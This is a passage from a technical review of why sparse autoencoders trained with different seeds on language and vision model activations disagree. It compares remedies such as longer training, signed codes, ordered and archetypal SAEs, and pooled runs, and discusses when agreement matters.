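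Reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data). At that stage, runs from different seeds agreed no better than random dictionaries. Agreement between TopK SAEs then rose for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at a mean nearest-neighbour cosine of 0.73, which is 2.44 times the random baseline of about 0.30.

The later gains came from further passes through the same data, so the earlier disagreement wasn't caused by a lack of data. Training hadn't finished, although it looked finished from the reconstruction error. In the theorem's terms, τ was already small compared with the total loss but still large compared with Δ(ε).

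This is not quite evidence for inferior minima, since a run stuck in one doesn't improve with more training. Tang and colleagues found that restarting inactive latents lowered the final loss, which is better evidence. The remaining gap between 0.73 and 1 in Liu's experiment could come from inferior minima, ties or the limited data.

Liu also trained SAEs on layer 21 of Pythia-410M, with widths from 1.3 to 10 times the effective rank of the activations. Wide SAEs at first seemed less stable, but with enough training, agreement reached between 4.3 and 4.7 times the random baseline at every width. Some of the apparent effect of width may therefore come from wider SAEs needing longer to train. But in this model's 1,024 dimensions, 4.5 times the baseline is probably a cosine of only about 0.5, so the runs did not fully agree even after longer training.

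High agreement early in training can also be misleading. When Liu restarted dead latents during training, agreement rose to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below that of SAEs trained without restarts. Perhaps the restarts gave latents in different runs similar new directions, which later training changed.

On larger models, agreement also tends to increase with training. In Song and colleagues' experiments on Pythia-160M, it rose steadily for several kinds of SAE, and for BatchTopK it was still rising after 250,000 steps. BatchTopK started with lower agreement than Gated SAEs but later overtook them. Which type of SAE agrees more can therefore depend on when training stops, and this may partly explain the conflicting results on TopK and L1-trained SAEs.

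### Can we tell scarce data from short training?

Most SAEs on language models learn from a stream of new text, so each additional training step also adds data. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increases agreement, and Song and colleagues also observed a rise, but we can't tell from either result whether the extra steps or the extra data helped.

Rare concepts have the same problem. The rarest latents in Song and colleagues' SAEs would be active at most about 1,200 times in 500 million training tokens. With roughly 2,000 tokens per step, such a latent is active in at most about one step in 200 and is updated little or not at all in the others. Its low agreement between runs could therefore come from having few examples or from having few updates.

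To separate the effects of scarce data and short training, one could train one group of SAEs on 5 million tokens for 100 passes and another on 500 million tokens for a single pass, with several seeds in each group and the same number of steps for both. If seeds agreed much better in the group with more data, scarce data would be the cause of the disagreement. If seeds agreed equally well in both groups, and much better than in SAEs trained on 5 million tokens for one pass, the cause would be short training.

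For some latents, neither explanation seems to be enough. Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, which increased both the data and the number of steps. The share of unstable latents fell at first but levelled off at about 8 percent. Unstable latents are also not always rare. In the main GPT-2 experiment, they averaged about 1.8 million examples each in a billion training tokens. A few very common latents could raise that average, but it would still be surprising if the typical unstable latent had too few examples. The instability that remains after so much training is more likely to come from inferior minima or from ties between dictionaries.

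## Can training be changed so that runs agree, and does agreement show that the answer is right?

Longer training does not make every latent stable, so researchers have also tried changing the SAE, its training text and how they combine runs. Each change also tests an explanation for why runs disagree. For example, if a better encoder makes runs agree, the old encoder probably caused some of the disagreement.

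### Signed codes, better conditioning and a stronger encoder

Nelson and colleagues made three changes to the TopK SAE, one after another:

1. The SAE keeps the k encoder outputs with the largest absolute values, so codes can be negative and one latent can represent both an atom and its opposite.
2. The loss includes a penalty of 0.1 times R, the measure of how far a set of 2k atoms is from being perpendicular.
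3. The encoder refines each code in five steps. Each step multiplies the previous code by a learned matrix S, adds W(x − b), and again keeps the k largest values. The matrix S lets the encoder correct for overlaps between active atoms.

They trained each version with several seeds, matched the latents by their atoms, and measured how much the sets of active latents overlapped. For comparison, they computed codes from the same dictionaries with orthogonal matching pursuit. All the SAEs had 4,096 latents and k = 40.

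| Version | Synthetic: error | Synthetic: overlap | Pythia-160M: error | Pythia-160M: overlap | Pythia-160M: overlap with solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 11% | 0.166 | 40% | 35% |
| Signed codes | 0.318 | 49% | 0.177 | 63% | 40% |
| With penalty added | 0.318 | 49% | 0.179 | 53% | 47% |
| With multi-step encoder added | 0.001 | 99.7% | 0.148 | 38% | 34% |

On the synthetic data, the first improvement comes mostly from fixing the plain TopK SAE's difficulty with negative coefficients. With signed codes, the solver's overlap was already 91 percent, so the atoms were good and the main remaining problem was the one-pass encoder. The multi-step encoder fixed that too, and the runs agreed almost perfectly. Random starts therefore need not leave an SAE stuck in a poor solution when the data follow x = Az exactly.

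Signed codes also increased agreement between runs on Pythia. Two runs shared about 31 of their 40 active latents on a typical input, up from about 23, though the error was slightly higher. The remaining disagreement was mostly in small coefficients, since the average distance between matched codes was only 21 percent of their average length. Some of the gain may come from the matching. If a dictionary contains both a and −a, a matching that ignores sign can pair a with the other run's −a, and those two latents are active on different inputs.

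On Pythia, the conditioning penalty reduced R from 0.183 to 0.114. The solver's codes agreed more, as the theory predicts for a better-conditioned dictionary, but the SAE's own codes agreed less. On DINOv2, a vision model, the penalty increased agreement for both the solver's codes and the SAE's.

The multi-step encoder gave the lowest error on Pythia and also the lowest agreement. The same happened on DINOv2, where the error fell from 0.237 to 0.191 and the overlap fell from 59 to 36 percent. These results suggest that the amortization gap is not the main reason runs disagree on real activations. They do not contradict the theorem by Nelson and colleagues, because an error of 0.148 is still far outside the range the theorem covers.

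Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining problem is optimisation. Alternatively, many different codes may fit the activations almost equally well, and a more flexible encoder may be able to reach more of them. The matrix S has 16.8 million entries, while W has 3.1 million. This flexibility helps every run find the answer when the data has a single exact one, but may otherwise give runs more ways to differ.

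### Putting the latents in order

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, try to make runs agree by giving each latent a fixed rank. Their ordered SAE minimises

Σ p(ℓ) ‖x − (z₁a₁ + … + z_ℓ a_ℓ)‖²

where the sum runs over ℓ from 1 to m and p(ℓ) is the weight on reconstructing x from the first ℓ latents alone. The first latents count in nearly every term, so the SAE benefits from using them for the most important patterns. Matryoshka SAEs, an earlier design, do this with a few nested groups of latents instead of ranking every one.

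Matching latents between runs already removes differences in their order, so an ordered loss can raise the measured agreement only if it also changes which atoms the SAE learns. Wang and colleagues state a theorem that if the true codes are non-negative and the spark exceeds 2k, every global minimum of the ordered loss is the true dictionary, with the most frequent atoms first.

This cannot hold for every choice of weights. Suppose k = 1 and the data are unit vectors, half of them at 0 degrees and half at 60 degrees. The true dictionary reconstructs half of the data from its first atom and all of it from both, so its average loss is 0.5 p(1). If we put the first atom at 30 degrees and use it for everything, the average loss is 0.25. The wrong dictionary therefore has a lower loss whenever p(1) is above 0.5. The theorem needs an additional condition that limits the weight on short prefixes.

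In a test with 100 true atoms in 80 dimensions, ordering raised the average similarity between learned and true atoms from 0.48 for an ordinary SAE to 0.81, and agreement between runs from 0.57 to 0.66. The results on Gemma-2-2B were weaker. The ranks of matched latents had a correlation of almost 0.8 between runs, but their atoms agreed less on average than those of Matryoshka SAEs. Ordered SAEs agreed more than Matryoshka SAEs only on the early latents, up to somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 of 4,096. They also had slightly worse reconstruction and took more compute to train.

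### Tying atoms to the data

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) restrict each atom to a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would take too much computation, so they average over 32,000 cluster centres of the data instead. A relaxed version lets each atom move a small distance away from its weighted average.

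On DINOv2, the mean matched cosine rose from 0.54 for a TopK SAE to 0.93 for the relaxed archetypal SAE, while the explained variance fell only from 89.5 to 89.3 percent. This is the largest reported gain in agreement on real activations with almost no loss of fit. If ties between dictionaries cause the disagreement, we would expect a rule that excludes most of the tied dictionaries to have this effect.

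But the rule may also give every run the same starting point. In the published pseudocode, each atom starts at the cluster centre with the same number. If the runs also share their cluster centres, they begin with identical dictionaries whatever the seed. When a concept fills a circle evenly, three atoms fit it equally well at any rotation, but runs that start those atoms in the same places could also end with them in the same places. One could test how much this matters by computing new cluster centres for each run from separate samples of the data.

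The constraint also brings some atoms much closer together. Mutual coherence rose from 0.73 to 0.97, so at least two atoms are only about 13 degrees apart. Codes that use such atoms are hard to determine, so they may be less stable than the dictionary. It is also unclear whether the method works for language, because Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction when they tried it on text activations.

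### Changing the training text

SAEs may also disagree because their training text is unlike the text the language model learned from. To avoid this, Cho, Oh and colleagues trained SAEs in *FaithfulSAE* (2025) on text that the language model itself generated from an empty prompt. They used two seeds and about 100 million tokens per SAE, and counted matched atoms with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

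With self-generated text, the two seeds shared 29 percent of their atoms on Pythia-2.8B, compared with 13 to 22 percent for three collections of instructions and answers. On Pythia-1.4B, self-generated text gave 71 percent, almost exactly the same as two of the instruction collections.

The advantage disappeared when Cho and colleagues compared self-generated text with ordinary web text. On all five models they tested, seeds agreed less when trained on self-generated text than on The Pile, a large and varied collection, and on four of the five they agreed less than on FineWeb, a collection of web pages. For Llama 3.1 8B, the shares were 9.1 percent with self-generated text, 10.7 percent with The Pile and 9.4 percent with FineWeb. Cho and colleagues suggest that their generated text was not varied enough, partly because it covered few of the possible first words. This would fit the uniqueness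 theorems, which require atoms to occur in many different combinations. With only two seeds per setting, though, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### Combining several runs

Gerasimov and colleagues built a new SAE from the latents that many runs share, instead of making single runs agree. They pooled the atoms of several GPT-2 runs and dropped any atom with a similarity of 0.7 or more to one already in the pool. They then selected the 16,384 atoms that reappeared most often and trained the resulting SAE for about 2 million more tokens.

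The new SAE contained far fewer unstable latents and explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. An SAE built from the least stable atoms did worse than one that started from random weights and trained for the same 2 million tokens. On standard tests, the SAE built from stable atoms was slightly better at two tasks and slightly worse at two others.

Part of the improvement in agreement is built into this method, because it selects atoms that reappeared. The fit did not change much, which is more informative. If single runs had been missing much better atoms that other runs found, we would expect the pooled dictionary to fit better than any one run's dictionary. A similar fit is easier to explain if many dictionaries are almost equally good. During the extra training, some of the selected atoms moved to directions that reappear less often, so unstable directions seem to help somewhat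 with reconstruction.

The main drawback is having to train several SAEs to get one, although a modest number is enough. Changing the activation function gives part of the benefit in a single run. In the same study, a JumpReLU SAE averaging 93 active latents and a TopK SAE with k = 80 both explained 90 percent of the variance. However, 4 percent of the JumpReLU SAE's latents were unstable, compared with 12 percent of the TopK SAE's.

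### Runs can agree on a wrong answer

Fel and colleagues tested principal component analysis and SAEs on collages of four objects, checking whether each kind of object had a component that detected it. On DINOv2 activations, principal component analysis, which always gives the same answer, scored 80 percent, about the same as an unstable TopK SAE at 81 percent. An archetypal SAE scored 95 percent. Reporting every object as absent would score between 56 and 80 percent, depending on the number of objects in the set, so principal component analysis and the TopK SAE both did poorly.

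SAEs can also share errors. In Wang and colleagues' synthetic test, ordinary SAEs had an average similarity of 0.57 to one another but only 0.48 to the true atoms. Unrelated dictionaries of this size would score below 0.3. If the runs had made independent errors, their agreement would have been about 0.48², or 0.23, so most of what they shared was wrong. The ordered SAE had a similarity of 0.81 to the true atoms, and 0.81² is 0.66, exactly the agreement that Wang and colleagues measured, which is consistent with independent errors. For the ordinary SAEs, agreement exceeded recovery, unlike in Song and colleagues' synthetic experiments, where agreement was in practice a lower bound on recovery.

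A remedy can also raise agreement while moving the learned atoms away from the true ones. In Nelson and colleagues' experiments on synthetic data with clustered atoms, the conditioning penalty reduced R from 0.229 to 0.095 and raised the mean matched cosine from 0.80 to 0.84. After they added the multi-step encoder, which fitted the data far better, R returned to 0.230. The true atoms probably have an R near 0.23 too, so the penalty seems to have made runs agree on atoms that were too far apart.

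Shared initial weights alone can also produce agreement. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the common seed of the Gemma Scope SAEs helped Balagansky and colleagues match latents between neighbouring layers. Wang and colleagues saw the effect directly in pairs of ordered SAEs trained on Pythia-70M, with a different text collection for each member of a pair. Pairs that started from the same weights had a mean matched cosine of 0.8, clearly higher than pairs with different seeds. Their later latents had hardly changed from their starting values.

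Runs can also agree on a wrong dictionary when k is wrong. Suppose a₁ and a₂ are perpendicular, and 45 percent of inputs are a₁, 45 percent are a₁ + a₂ and 10 percent are a₂. If an SAE has two latents and k = 1, the best dictionary contains a₁ and an atom 48 degrees away from it, between a₁ and a₂. Every run that reaches the optimum finds these two atoms, but the second is 42 degrees from a₂.

*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports such mixing in a larger simulation, where inputs had 11 active atoms on average. SAEs with the correct sparsity learned the true atoms. With an average of 5 active latents, they combined atoms that tend to occur together, and the error affected every latent. With 18, they also learned mixtures, but many latents were still correct.

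Comparing seeds may not reveal this problem. In Song and colleagues' synthetic experiments, a k that was too small or too large reduced both agreement and recovery, and they recommend using agreement to choose k. On real activations, however, agreement was often highest at the smallest k tried. Choosing k by agreement alone could therefore make it too small, which was the more damaging error in the simulation.

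A human-readable explanation does not show that a latent is correct either. Gerasimov and colleagues report a finding by Heap and colleagues that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights can produce latents with plausible explanations. Comparing seeds can expose many of these latents, as it did for GPT-2 with random weights, but it cannot confirm that the stable ones are correct.

### How much does agreement matter?

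Song and colleagues argue that researchers should report agreement between runs as routinely as reconstruction error, and break it down by how often latents are active. Their reasons are largely practical. If each run gives different latents, researchers have to interpret them all again, and others cannot easily replicate a finding about a particular latent. Agreement gives outsiders some reason to trust explanations that come from private data. Methods that steer a language model or remove knowledge from it by changing particular latents also assume that those latents are well defined.

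Nelson and colleagues call identifiability a "bare minimum" for some uses, because if two SAEs lead to different mechanisms for the same behaviour, they cannot both be right. This is too strong when the SAEs have fewer latents than there are true atoms, since each can then recover different atoms. Two runs can also learn different axes for the same plane. In both cases, the disagreement is a reason not to treat either dictionary as complete or unique, but the latents may still describe real structure.

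Paulo and Belrose disagree with Song and colleagues. They regard an SAE as a useful way of dividing up activations, not as a list of the features that the language model really uses. On this view, several divisions can be good, and researchers can divide each category further when they need to. Song and colleagues reply that a useful division is more valuable if its parts are stable. They accept a single run for exploration, but want evidence of stability for claims about causes or safety.

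For some uses, researchers can test an SAE's performance directly. Nelson and colleagues ran four standard tests on their Pythia SAEs. The version with signed codes alone agreed most across seeds but came last in three tests: preserving the language model's predictions, detecting known concepts and removing one concept without affecting others. The differences were small, particularly for detecting concepts, but they don't suggest that higher agreement makes an SAE more useful. Someone who wants to steer a model with one latent can measure the effect on the model's output, even if the latent doesn't appear in other runs.

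Agreement matters more when the conclusion depends on having a complete list of features. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope of listing all of a model's features to check, for example, that it will never lie. Because many latents appear in only one of several runs, a search through a single SAE could easily miss a relevant concept. Searching several runs would reduce that risk but would not reveal a concept absent from all of them.
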